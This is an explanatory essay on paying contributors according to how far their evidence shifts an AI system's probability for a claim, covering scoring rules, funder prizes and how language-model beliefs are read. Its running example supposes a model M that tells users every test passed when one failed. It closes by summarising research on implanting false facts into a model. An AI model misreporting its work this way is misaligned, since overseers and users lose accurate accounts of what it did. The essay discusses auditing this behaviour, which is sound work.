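# Paying contributors by how much their evidence changes an AI system's conclusions

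## The idea and the tools it needs

An AI system can assign a probability to a claim and revise it after reading new evidence. The payment schemes described here base contributors' pay on that revision. The sponsor, who runs the scheme, publishes a claim and the system's current probability for it. A contributor, either a person or a program, submits something that bears on the claim, such as a document, a measurement or a correction to an earlier submission. The system reads the submission and assigns a new probability. The sponsor pays the contributor according to how the submission changed the probability, and the next contributor starts from the new probability.

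The system's "belief" means the probability it states and implies nothing about inner experience. Its belief before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and its belief afterward is the posterior. Some claims eventually get a ground truth, a correct answer that comes from an event, a measurement or a trusted audit. Many never do, and this affects the design of the payment more than almost anything else.

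Most paid investigation doesn't tie pay to how much the evidence changes a conclusion. An investigator paid by the hour earns as much for an afternoon that turns up nothing as for one that overturns the claim. A fixed bounty pays for an item that fits a description, such as a reproducible bug, so the sponsor has to know in advance what to describe. A prize goes to the best entry after a deadline, and a runner-up who found nearly as much may get nothing. If the sponsor pays by the change in the AI system's belief, nobody has to specify the evidence beforehand, and a modest finding still earns a small payment. However, the contributor takes on the risk of finding nothing, which the sponsor bears under hourly pay, and the sponsor has to trust how the AI system updates.

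### A disputed claim about model M

One example is a claim about M, a language model that writes software: *model M hides its own mistakes from users in more than 5% of long coding tasks*. An audit could settle the claim, but it would be expensive. Skilled reviewers would draw a large random sample of M's long tasks and compare what M did with what it told the user. Until someone pays for the audit, a second AI system assigns the claim a probability of 0.20.

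Contributors can search the logs of M's sessions for a certain kind of extract, say one in which a test fails and M's closing message reports that every test passed. Suppose that a search turns up such an extract with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. (The second figure is not zero because a model that hides mistakes in 3% of its tasks still leaves some extracts of this kind behind.) Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

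P(claim | extract) = P(extract | claim) × P(claim) / P(extract)

The denominator is the total probability of finding an extract, whether the claim is true or false: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. So the posterior after a find is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. An empty search has probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, so the posterior after one is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72) = 0.10.

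The same calculation is easier to follow in whole numbers. Suppose 20 of 100 models in M's position fit the claim. Searches find an extract for 12 of those 20 and for 8 of the other 80. So 12 of the 20 models with an extract fit the claim, compared with 8 of the 80 without one. In terms of odds, finding an extract multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 4 by six (0.6 divided by 0.1), which gives 6 to 4.

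Before the search, the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20. This holds for any evidence and any prior. A contributor who searches honestly and agrees with the system about the probabilities therefore cannot expect to push the belief in a direction chosen beforehand. Someone who can reliably push it upwards is either exploiting a flaw in how the system updates or leaving out failed searches.

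The figures 0.6 and 0.1 in the example are assumptions. A real system would have to estimate them from the text of the extract and any information it has about how the contributor searched.

### Scoring a probability

The audit will find the claim true or false, but neither result would show that a probability of 0.60 or 0.20 was correct. The sponsor can still score each probability against the result, and the scoring formula determines whether people have reason to report the probability they believe.

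Weather forecasters met this problem first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast will score well is often easier than predicting the weather. He proposed adding up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. On ten actual rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19, while stating a 0.3 chance of rain every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. Two years later, I. J. Good proposed using the logarithm of the stated probability instead.

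For a yes-or-no claim, write q for the stated probability. The two scores are then:

- quadratic score: −(1 − q)² if the claim is true, −q² if it is false
- log score: ln q if the claim is true, ln(1 − q) if it is false

Higher is better in both. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses this convention, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that most of the more recent literature flips the sign and treats the score as a loss. A belief of 0.60 gets a log score of −0.51 if the audit confirms the claim and −0.92 if the audit refutes it.

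Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster who states her true belief gets the highest expected score available to her, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. For the log score the proof takes a few lines. Let p be what the forecaster really believes and q what she states. Her expected score is

L(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is

L′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

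The slope is positive while q is below p, zero at q = p, and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when the stated probability equals the true belief. The quadratic score's slope is 2(p − q), so its expected score also peaks at q = p. Under the log score, someone who believes 0.60 expects −0.67 if they say 0.60 and −0.98 if they say 0.90.

It is easy to choose a payment rule that isn't proper. The most natural-looking rule pays the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under it, a person who believes 0.60 and states q expects 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which rises with q, so she should claim to be certain. A sponsor might also like to pay for the share of the old error that a new number removes. Meteorologists do something similar with "skill scores", and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. In the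 case of M, the old belief of 0.20 has a quadratic error of 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.04 if it is false. Dividing by the old error therefore makes an error of a given size reduce the payment sixteen times as much when the claim is false, and a person who believes 0.60 does best by stating about 0.09.

A proper score stays proper if the sponsor multiplies it by a positive constant, or adds or subtracts an amount the forecaster cannot influence. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, write the log score as a constant plus b times the logarithm, where b converts the score into money. The sponsor can also subtract the old belief's score, and so pay for the improvement, because the forecaster who supplies the new belief cannot change the old one.

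The sponsor needs people to search for evidence as well as report it honestly. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who must state the chance that a biased coin lands heads tomorrow and who may flip it today at a fixed cost per flip. An expert who never flips and answers one half is honest but nearly useless. Every proper rule gives her an incentive to answer truthfully, but the rules differ in how much flipping they make worthwhile. The paper derives an index that ranks the rules by the error the expert is left with when flips are cheap. A sponsor who wants people to read through M's logs must likewise choose a rule that makes the reading worthwhile, and the size of b matters at least as much as the shape of the formula.

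### When honesty is the best strategy

Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best strategy under stated assumptions. The proof above depends on the assumption that the forecaster cares only about her expected payment, so she does not mind risk and does not own shares in the company that makes M.

It also concerns a person who states a probability, whereas in the loop the contributor hands over evidence and the AI system states the probability. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) describes a mechanism that takes reports of what people know, computes the probability that follows, and applies a proper score to it. If the contributor and the mechanism start from the same prior and read the evidence the same way, a truthful report makes the mechanism score the contributor's own belief, and no other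 report has a higher expected score.

This condition cannot be taken for granted with language models. Suppose the system overreacts to the log extract and raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.95, while the contributor rightly thinks it should be 0.60. A contributor paid by the improvement in log score would then expect to lose 0.17 by submitting genuine evidence, and would do better to withhold it.

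When one person's payment depends on what others report, the usual approach is to look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing theirs alone. There can be more than one, as with driving on the right and driving on the left. Showing that honesty is an equilibrium therefore does not show that people will end up in it, and the same scheme can have another equilibrium in which everyone submits rubbish. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, note that if nobody gets paid at all, honest reporting is already an equilibrium, but so is every other way of reporting, since no report earns more than another. They therefore ask for a strict equilibrium, in which a person who alone departs from honesty ends up worse off.

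### Three readings of "how much"

"How much the evidence changed the conclusion" can mean the size of the shift, the gain in accuracy, or the gain in the decision that somebody takes. The first two already come apart for M:

| Result of the search | Belief | Size of shift | Change in log score if the audit confirms the claim | Change in log score if the audit refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract found | 0.20 → 0.60 | 0.40 | +1.10 | −0.69 |
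| Nothing found | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.69 | +0.12 |

A sponsor who pays by how much evidence shifts the AI system's conclusion can pay at once, without an audit. The payment for a given shift is the same whether the claim is true or false and whether the extract is real or forged.

In 2022 a philanthropic funder, the Future Fund, offered money on roughly this basis, with its own judgement in place of an AI system's. Nick Beckstead announced prizes for analysis that moved the fund's probabilities about AI. For example, the fund put a 15% probability on humanity going extinct or losing most of its potential through loss of control of AI, given that human-level AI arrives by 2070. Moving that figure to 7% or to 35% would earn $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. Beckstead acknowledged in a footnote that this might encourage people to hold views different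 from the fund's, and thought it hard to avoid when the aim was to find information that changes decisions. Because entrants might also doubt that the fund would admit a mistake, a panel of outside forecasters was to review some entries and could trigger smaller awards. Then FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead wrote that a payout had become very unlikely. Another funder, Open Philanthropy, ran its own AI worldviews contest in 2023.

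Paying for accuracy means waiting for the ground truth, and a contributor who found a genuine extract still loses money if the audit contradicts the conclusion it supports. Over many such cases, though, the contributor gains on average. If 0.60 is the right belief, the expected gain is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.38, which is the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one.

On the third reading, evidence is valuable to the extent that it improves the sponsor's decisions. If the sponsor would order the audit at either 0.20 or 0.60, an extract that raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60 doesn't improve the decision. A much smaller shift can be worth a great deal if it changes what the sponsor does. Ronald Howard worked out how to price information this way in 1966, and the result is called the value of information. GiveWell's *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques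 of our cost-effectiveness analyses* took a similar approach. The charity evaluator asked for critiques that could lead to "substantial improvements of our overall allocation of funds", a criterion about grants rather than probabilities. It received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes.

### Many contributors, and claims nobody checks

A scoring rule on its own deals with one person and one checkable claim. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) addresses the case where several people give different estimates of the same thing and there is no good way to pool them. Betting markets do pool opinions, but trading stops when one person knows something and the others know they don't. Hanson's solution was the market scoring rule, which pays each person the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced.

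Miller and colleagues addressed how to reward honest ratings when there is no ground truth to check them against. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreeing with others would encourage her to hide her experience. Under their method, peer prediction, her payment depends instead on how well her report predicts another rater's.

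The standard tool for dividing credit is the Shapley value, which Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, dates to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Conitzer combined several of these pieces, using proper scores for the payments and including the Shapley value among the ideas for dividing them, but warned that the design was probably not practical. People would have to be able to submit remarks about, for example, how motivated a candidate's campaign staff seemed, and he found it "hard to imagine" a mechanism that could take in arbitrary sentences, work out a probability and pay accordingly. Language models now routinely take in such sentences and give a probability, but it is not guaranteed to be the one Bayes' rule would give.

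## What counts as a change in a conclusion

When the extract from M's logs moves the belief from 0.20 to 0.60, the log score rises by ln 3 (1.099) if the audit confirms the claim and falls by ln 2 (0.693) if the audit refutes it. Nobody knows the audit's result when the extract arrives, so a sponsor who wants to value the extract at that point has to average the two changes. The average depends on whose probability is used to weight them.

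### The expected gain in score

Suppose the posterior is correct, so that claims like this one, with evidence like this, turn out true 60% of the time. Write q for the prior and p for the posterior. The expected gain in log score is then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the definition of the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior. For M it comes to 0.382. The figure can never be negative, because under a proper scoring rule a person who believes p expects no other number, the old q included, to score better.

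All of this depends on the posterior being correct. Someone who has not seen the extract, or doesn't trust it, still assigns a probability of 0.20 and expects the move to change the score by 0.2 × 1.099 − 0.8 × 0.693 = −0.335. The move improves the score on average only if the correct probability is above 0.387.

The quadratic score works the same way. It improves by 0.48 if the claim is true and falls by 0.32 if it is false, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.16. This is the square of the 0.40 shift, and the expected gain is (p − q)² for any pair of beliefs p and q.

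Both figures assume the search has found an extract. Before the search, there is a 0.20 chance of finding one, with an expected log gain of 0.382, and a 0.80 chance of finding nothing, with an expected log gain of 0.037. The probability-weighted average is 0.106. This is the mutual information between the search result and the claim, or how much the sponsor learns about the claim from the search on average. Under the quadratic measure, the average is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.04.

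A sponsor who paid for reduced uncertainty, which is how textbooks often describe information, would fine the person who found the extract and reward the person who found nothing. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest at even odds. The extract moves the belief about M from 0.20 to 0.60, which is closer to even odds, so entropy rises from 0.500 to 0.673. An empty search lowers it from 0.500 to 0.325. Averaged over both results, the reduction is again 0.106, but the figures for each result do not match the earlier ones.

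Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, object to the uncertainty reading with a case of five rival hypotheses, one with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.1 each. An experiment that moves all five to 0.2 increases uncertainty, and one that swaps the probabilities of the leading hypothesis and a rival leaves uncertainty unchanged. Yet either result would be more worth publishing than one that changed nothing. They propose reading mutual information as an expected reduction in inaccuracy, with inaccuracy measured by the log score.

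### What the extract is worth to a decision

Suppose the sponsor has to decide whether to release M. Releasing it earns 1 if the claim is false and loses 3 if the claim is true, and holding it back earns 0. If the belief that the claim is true is p, releasing M has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p, so the sponsor should release M when p is below 0.25.

At a belief of 0.20, the sponsor would release M and expect to earn 0.2. If the extract raises the belief to 0.60, release has an expected payoff of −1.4, so the sponsor holds M back and the extract is worth the 1.4 loss it avoids. An empty search lowers the belief to 0.10 and raises the expected payoff of release from 0.2 to 0.6. That is good news about M, but the sponsor would have released M anyway, so the empty search is worth 0. Before anyone has searched, the expected value of the search is 0.20 × 1.4 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.28.

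This measure depends heavily on where the belief starts. A move from 0.24 to 0.60 is worth 1.4, but a move to 0.60 from 0.26 is worth nothing, because the sponsor was already holding M back.

### Which measures match some decision

The KL divergence, the squared shift and the value to the release decision give quite different figures for the same extract. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show what they have in common. They call a measure of news valid if there is some decision problem in which it equals the value of the news: the expected benefit, judged by the new belief, of switching from the old best action to the new one. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it meets three conditions:

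- News that leaves the belief unchanged counts as zero.
- No news counts as less than zero.
- When two pieces of news arrive, the expected total does not depend on which comes first.

The proof that these conditions are enough constructs a decision problem. The decision-maker states a probability, and her penalty is the distance, according to the measure, between that probability and the truth. This penalty is a proper scoring rule. It is the log score when the measure is the KL divergence and the quadratic score when the measure is the squared shift.

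The plain distance between two beliefs, which is probably the first thing a sponsor would think of, fails the condition about order. The audit of M settles the claim completely, so a search adds nothing after it. A search before the audit should then add nothing to the total either, and under plain distance it does:

| Measure | Search | Audit after the search | Total | Audit with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
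| Plain distance | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Squared distance | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| KL divergence | 0.1057 | 0.3947 | 0.5004 | 0.5004 |
| Value to the release decision | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under plain distance, the sponsor expects to pay a quarter more when somebody searches the logs first, although everyone ends up knowing the same thing. This happens because evidence sometimes moves the belief temporarily in the wrong direction. If the search finds an extract and the audit then clears M, the belief rises by 0.40 and then falls by 0.60, ending only 0.20 from where it began. Squared distance also overpays for such reversals, but it underpays for small steps in one direction. For example, going from 0.20 to 0.60 in two equal steps earns 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, compared with 0.16 for a single jump. For honest evidence, the two effects cancel on average. Plain distance has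 only the overpayment, and Frankel and Kamenica show that every metric, meaning any distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, fails for this reason.

### Choosing a measure

If only the release of M is at stake, the value to that decision correctly measures what the sponsor gains, but it is an awkward basis for pay. A contributor who moves the belief from 0.20 to 0.24 earns nothing, and the next one, who moves it from 0.24 to 0.60, earns 1.4, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to go first. If the cutoff is published, the company that makes M also knows exactly how far it needs to push the belief.

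Most sponsors will use a belief for several decisions, including some that haven't come up yet. Frankel and Kamenica show that for yes-or-no claims, every valid measure is equivalent to a weighted collection of simple decisions like the release of M, each with its own cutoff. The squared distance weights all cutoffs equally, while the KL divergence weights a cutoff r by 1/(r(1 − r)), so cutoffs near 0 and 1 count far more than those in the middle.

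The difference matters most for rare and serious faults. Suppose evidence moves the belief that M would help a user build a weapon from 0.001 to 0.01. The squared distance is 0.000081, slightly less than for a move from 0.50 to 0.51. The KL divergence is 0.014, about seventy times as large as for that same move. A sponsor who would act on a 1% chance of such a fault should prefer the log score. The choice matters less for the claim about hidden mistakes, where the cutoff is 0.25.

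Roche and Shogenji favour the log score for a different reason. They argue that it is the only strictly proper rule that is monotonic, meaning roughly that a higher probability for the true answer always gets a better score. With three or more possible answers, the quadratic score also depends on how the forecaster spreads the remaining probability over the false ones. A yes-or-no claim has only one false answer, so this argument doesn't settle the choice of score for M.

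Even when the sponsor pays by log score, it can base the budget on the search's value to the decision. Beforehand, the search is worth 0.28 and has an expected log gain of 0.106, so the sponsor expects to pay no more than the search is worth if the liquidity parameter b is at most about 2.6. With b at 2.6, someone who finds an extract expects to receive about 0.99, and someone who searches honestly and finds nothing expects about 0.10.

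Reading and checking submissions also takes time. In *What is Newsworthy?*, Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) study a news outlet that knows what happened and must decide whether to report it to a consumer whose time is valuable. Under the reporting policy that is best for the consumer, the outlet is more likely to report when a proper score, measured against what the consumer already believed, is higher. A sponsor with a limited number of reviewers could rank submissions the same way and leave those with the smallest shifts unread.

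### Paying for the shift alone

All of these measures can be computed as soon as the system revises its belief, but if the sponsor pays immediately, without an audit, it can end up paying two people for changes that cancel out. Suppose a contributor submits the extract and the belief rises from 0.20 to 0.60. A friend then submits a maintenance report showing that the failed test was itself broken and that M's closing message was right, and the belief returns to 0.20. Under plain distance, the sponsor pays 0.40 twice. Under squared distance, it pays 0.16 twice, and under KL divergence, it pays 0.382 for the rise and 0.335 for the fall. Even if payment is based on the value to the release decision, the sponsor pays 1.4 and then 0.2.

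This can happen even when both documents are genuine. A contributor who had both from the start would earn nothing for submitting them together, but 0.717 under the KL divergence for submitting them a day apart. If the sponsor waits for the audit and pays each person the actual change in score, the payments for the two moves cancel.

Frankel and Kamenica do have a result about immediate payment. In their model, a seller receives one piece of information in each of two periods. She may withhold the first piece or give a weaker signal at first, but she must reveal everything by the end of the second period. After each period, the buyer pays her an amount that depends on the beliefs before and after. The payment is never negative, and it is zero if the belief doesn't change. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the seller never gains by delaying if and only if the payment formula is a valid measure.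 Even then she is only indifferent to delay, because any formula that sometimes gave her a reason to reveal information early would at other times give her a reason to wait.

This property is useful but narrower than a sponsor needs. The seller in the model decides about her first piece without knowing what her second will be, whereas the contributor with both documents can plan the round trip.

A sponsor can look for such planning by comparing payments with the uncertainty removed across many claims. When evidence arrives honestly and the system updates by Bayes' rule, the total of the KL payments equals the fall in entropy on average. For the claim about M, that average total cannot exceed 0.500, even if the evidence settles the claim completely. The round trip pays 0.717 and removes no uncertainty. One history like this could be bad luck, but if payments regularly exceed the uncertainty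 removed, either the system updates badly or contributors have learned to exploit it. Frankel and Kamenica credit Augenblick and Rabin with using the quadratic form of this comparison to test whether people's beliefs follow Bayes' rule.

At least one working system rewards the shift alone. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches datasets for surprising findings. A language model proposes a hypothesis, gives its belief, runs code to test the hypothesis on the data and gives its belief again. The program measures surprise by a KL divergence, but counts it only if the average belief crosses 0.5. M's move from 0.20 to 0.60 would therefore count and a move from 0.20 to 0.45 would not, much as in a release decision with a cutoff of 0.5. Over 21 datasets, the program found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods, and domain experts were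 surprised by about two-thirds of those it found. No outsider was trying to collect the reward, and the program produced the evidence itself by running code. The experiment therefore tests whether belief shift is a sensible thing to look for, but gives little evidence about whether it is safe to pay for.

Even without an adversary, the program gave itself too much reward. It compared every new result with what the language model believed before the search began, so a finding that followed from earlier findings could count as a surprise. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its prior, and the number of surprises fell by 37.5%. Human experts in neuroscience and social science judged that earlier findings already bore on 30% and 25%, respectively, of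 the supposed surprises they examined. Correcting the reward did not by itself make the search find more that was new. The yield of real surprises rose, by 31% on average, when the program also skipped hypotheses that earlier results had largely answered and searched more widely.

A sponsor who runs many related claims about M has the same problem. If one extract has already strengthened the belief that M hides mistakes in long tasks, the prior for a claim about M's long database tasks should rise before anyone submits evidence on it. Otherwise a contributor can collect payment again for the same discovery.

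### Buying evidence from an untrusted seller

A proposal from an online forum deliberately rewards changing a conclusion back and forth. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, and someone she doesn't trust holds most of the evidence. She can check that each item he shows her is real, but he chooses which items to show, so he could probably make a case for either answer. Under the proposal, he earns a fee every time she changes her mind within a fixed period. If he stopped while she held an answer that the full evidence would overturn, he could earn another fee by showing her the rest. So the strategy that earns him the most must leave her with the answer that the full evidence supports.

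Suppose that, for M, "changing the buyer's mind" means crossing the release cutoff of 0.25, and that the seller holds both the extract and the maintenance report. He shows her the extract, she decides to hold M back, and he collects a fee. If he kept the report to himself, she would be left with the wrong decision and he would lose a second fee, so he shows it, collects again, and she releases M. Paying him by the item or by the hour would not have given him this incentive. Paying for the round trip was wasteful under the previous scheme, but here it secures full disclosure.

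The buyer could cheat by changing her mind and refusing to admit it. The proposed solution is for her to commit in advance to act, or to bet, on her official belief when the period ends, so that lying about it would harm her.

The argument is sound, but it guarantees only that the buyer ends up on the correct side of the cutoff. The seller may leave her at 0.24 when the full evidence would take her to 0.02. Paying this way can also be expensive, because a seller with ten extracts and ten equally strong rebuttals can alternate them and collect twenty fees for returning the belief to 0.20. A cap on the number of fees would limit the bill but remove the guarantee, since a seller who has reached the cap no longer cares where he stops. Someone whose evidence all supports the current answer earns nothing for showing it, however much more confident it would make the buyer. If the seller is the company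 that makes M, the fee for the last change of mind has to exceed what the company would gain from a release.

The scheme also assumes that the seller already has the evidence. It gives him a reason to hand over everything he has, but only a weak reason to look for more, because he can't know whether what he finds next will change the buyer's mind.

*AI safety via market making* describes training AI models with a related reward. One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure, and a second model is rewarded for producing text that changes this prediction as much as possible. The first model is meant to learn to anticipate every argument, until nothing the second could produce would change its prediction.

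A critic of the idea gave the example of a hundred tossed coins. The person has to estimate the number of heads but can look at only one coin at a time, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. Each coin the second model reveals moves the estimate by half a head. Under plain distance, the second model earns 50 by revealing the coins one by one but only about 4 on average by revealing them all at once. So it has a strong reason to reveal them slowly and none to let the first model settle on the answer. The squared distance removes this incentive because a hundred moves of one half earn 25 in total, and revealing all the coins at once also earns 25 on average.

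### Prizes for changing a sponsor's mind

Several funders have paid people for changing the funders' minds, without waiting for an outcome. They avoided paying for round trips mostly by paying once, after a deadline. For the Future Fund's 2022 prize for moving its stated probabilities about AI, Beckstead also specified that each of the largest prize categories could pay out only once, and that if one person's research led to several updates, the fund might pay only the largest prize. The fund also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of its questions, even if it moved no probability. This is a partial way to pay for evidence that confirms what a sponsor already thinks.

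The thresholds for the $1.5 million prize, 3% and 75%, were lopsided around the fund's 15% probability of catastrophe. Because the average of the possible posteriors must equal the prior, honest evidence can raise a 15% probability to 75% in at most 20% of cases, but can lower it to 3% in up to 88%. An entrant with no view on the question who cared only about the money would have done better to look for reassuring evidence. The fund chose large thresholds because large changes would have clearer consequences for its work, and a given consequence may well require a bigger change in one direction than in the other. But the prize then pays much more for some evidence than its rarity justifies.

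FTX's bankruptcy ended that experiment before it produced results. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, which offered $225,000 in six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. It gave 67% of the judging weight to considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive or how dangerous it might be, and 33% to clarifying the concepts. A change in the shape of a judge's probability distribution counted even if the central estimate stayed the same. The funder kept the judges anonymous so that entrants could not write for one person's beliefs, but it published the range of their probabilities of catastrophe given human-level AI by 2070, which ran from about 5% to about 50%. An essay that argued for 10% would have had to raise some judges' estimates and lower others'.

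The contest drew 135 submissions. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and sometimes liked an essay for arguing crisply for a conclusion they rejected. He thought a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. When a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy's views had moved, the reply was that the winning essays had not moved the judges very much as a group. Open Philanthropy also made a separate award of $75,000, larger than any of the contest prizes, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI, though the work had not been submitted to the contest.

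GiveWell awarded $20,000 to each of the two winning entries in its 2022 contest. It expected one to change its cost-effectiveness estimate for a water programme by roughly 5 to 10%, and thought the other might change how it handled uncertainty in general. It did not expect the entries to add or remove any recommended charity, though they might shift money between programmes. GiveWell expected an earlier critique, which had inspired the contest, to lower its estimate for deworming by 10 to 30%. It thought that this would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding, and made a $20,000 grant to the critique's authors' institute.

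The amount of money redirected doesn't measure the value of the information, so this may be less of a bargain than it looks. Moving $5 million from one programme to another that does 10% more good per dollar is worth about as much as giving the first programme an extra $500,000. To value the critique the way the extract is valued in the release decision, GiveWell would have needed an estimate of how much better the new use of the money was.

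In the most recent of these contests, held in 2026, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) asked for methods of building reliable knowledge bases with AI and announced that the size of each award would reflect "how much an entry moves us". By October it had awarded more than $200,000. The entries were workflows and tools, so the phrase referred to how impressed the judges were, and an entry could win without changing any stated probability. One of the test cases was the origin of COVID-19, on which six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence had reached answers spanning 23 orders of magnitude. All six analysts could have applied Bayes' rule correctly and still disagreed about how much the evidence should change anyone's conclusion, because the rule takes the strength of each piece of evidence as an input.

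## How a language model's belief is read and moved

The six analysts of COVID-19's origin disagreed about how much weight to give the evidence, and an AI system that reads M's logs has to make the same kind of judgement. The sponsor also needs a dependable way to read the resulting probability, because it pays for the difference between two readings and noise in either one affects the payment.

### Getting a number out of the model

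The simplest method is to ask. The sponsor describes the claim and the evidence, and the model writes a number such as 0.20.

A sponsor with access to the model's internal scores can use token probabilities instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and computes a probability for every token it could write next. Suppose the sponsor asks whether the claim about M is true, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.12 and "no" a probability of 0.48. The two probabilities add up to 0.60, so the share for "yes" is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20.

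The sponsor can also ask the model the same question many times and average the numbers it gives, or count how often it answers yes. In a forecasting pipeline, a program first searches for relevant documents and shows them to the model, then collects several forecasts and combines them.

Researchers disagree about which method gives the best probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies that variously favoured stated numbers, token probabilities and agreement among samples, and shows that the best method can depend on how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers. The benefit of web search is clearer. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at matching scientific claims to the right confidence level from 48.7% to 89.3%. But if the pipeline finds a news story between two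 readings, the sponsor will pay the contributor for the journalist's work, so the pipeline has to freeze the set of retrieved documents while it measures a submission.

The wording and order of the questions also affect the answers. *Look It Up* (2025) put 100 queries to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet with two equivalent requests for a confidence score. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, which leaves about a quarter of the variation in one set unexplained by the other. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence was more robust to rewording the request for an answer (0.986 on average) than to rewording the request for the confidence itself (0.913), and smaller models were less robust. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and a Claude model gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they estimated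 the likelihoods (the equivalents of 0.6 and 0.1) before or after the prior and posterior.

Even a little noise in the readings can be expensive for the sponsor. Suppose repeated readings of the same belief scatter around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a contributor submits a blank page. The old and new readings will differ by chance, with an average squared difference of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 and an average KL divergence of about 0.016. A sponsor who pays for the shift alone therefore pays about as much for 25 blank pages as for the extract. Averaging 25 readings each time cuts the expected payment for a blank page to about 0.0006. If the sponsor waits for the audit and pays the change in log score, blank pages earn nothing on average, unless the contributor can query the same model privately and submits a blank page only when the published figure looks unusually far off.

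Models also tend to give round numbers. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for written probabilities, and each model used fewer than 100 distinct values in 13,056 answers. A modest piece of evidence may therefore move the stated number by 0.05 or not at all. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points to a worse case, in which a model already states 100% and further support can't raise the number, even if it influences the model. Under the log score, a stated 100% also risks an infinite loss, so the sponsor should cap the number at, say, 0.99.

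Finally, readings from separate conversations may be inconsistent with each other. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed basic rules, such as that an event can't be less likely than a narrower version of it. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the model gave all its answers in one chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A sponsor with several related claims about M should therefore ask about them in one chat.

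### Temporary and lasting changes

Evidence that the sponsor places in the model's context, the text it reads before answering, affects only that conversation. If the sponsor starts a new one without the extract, the model's belief in the claim returns to 0.20. Retraining changes the model's weights, the stored numbers it computes with, so it affects every later conversation. With a knowledge base, the sponsor stores accepted evidence in a database and adds the relevant items to the context whenever it asks about the claim. The weights stay the same, but the change lasts until somebody deletes the evidence.

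Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts: convincing instructions in the prompt, direct edits to the weights, and retraining on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with ordinary web text. Direct editing mostly failed. Prompting worked well on practical tasks. For example, a model told that cakes bake at 450°F would use that temperature when it wrote code for an oven. But the prompted model often gave up the fact when the researchers told it to check the fact against common sense or had a second model argue against it. The retrained model usually kept the fact and defended it, unless the fact contradicted basic science.

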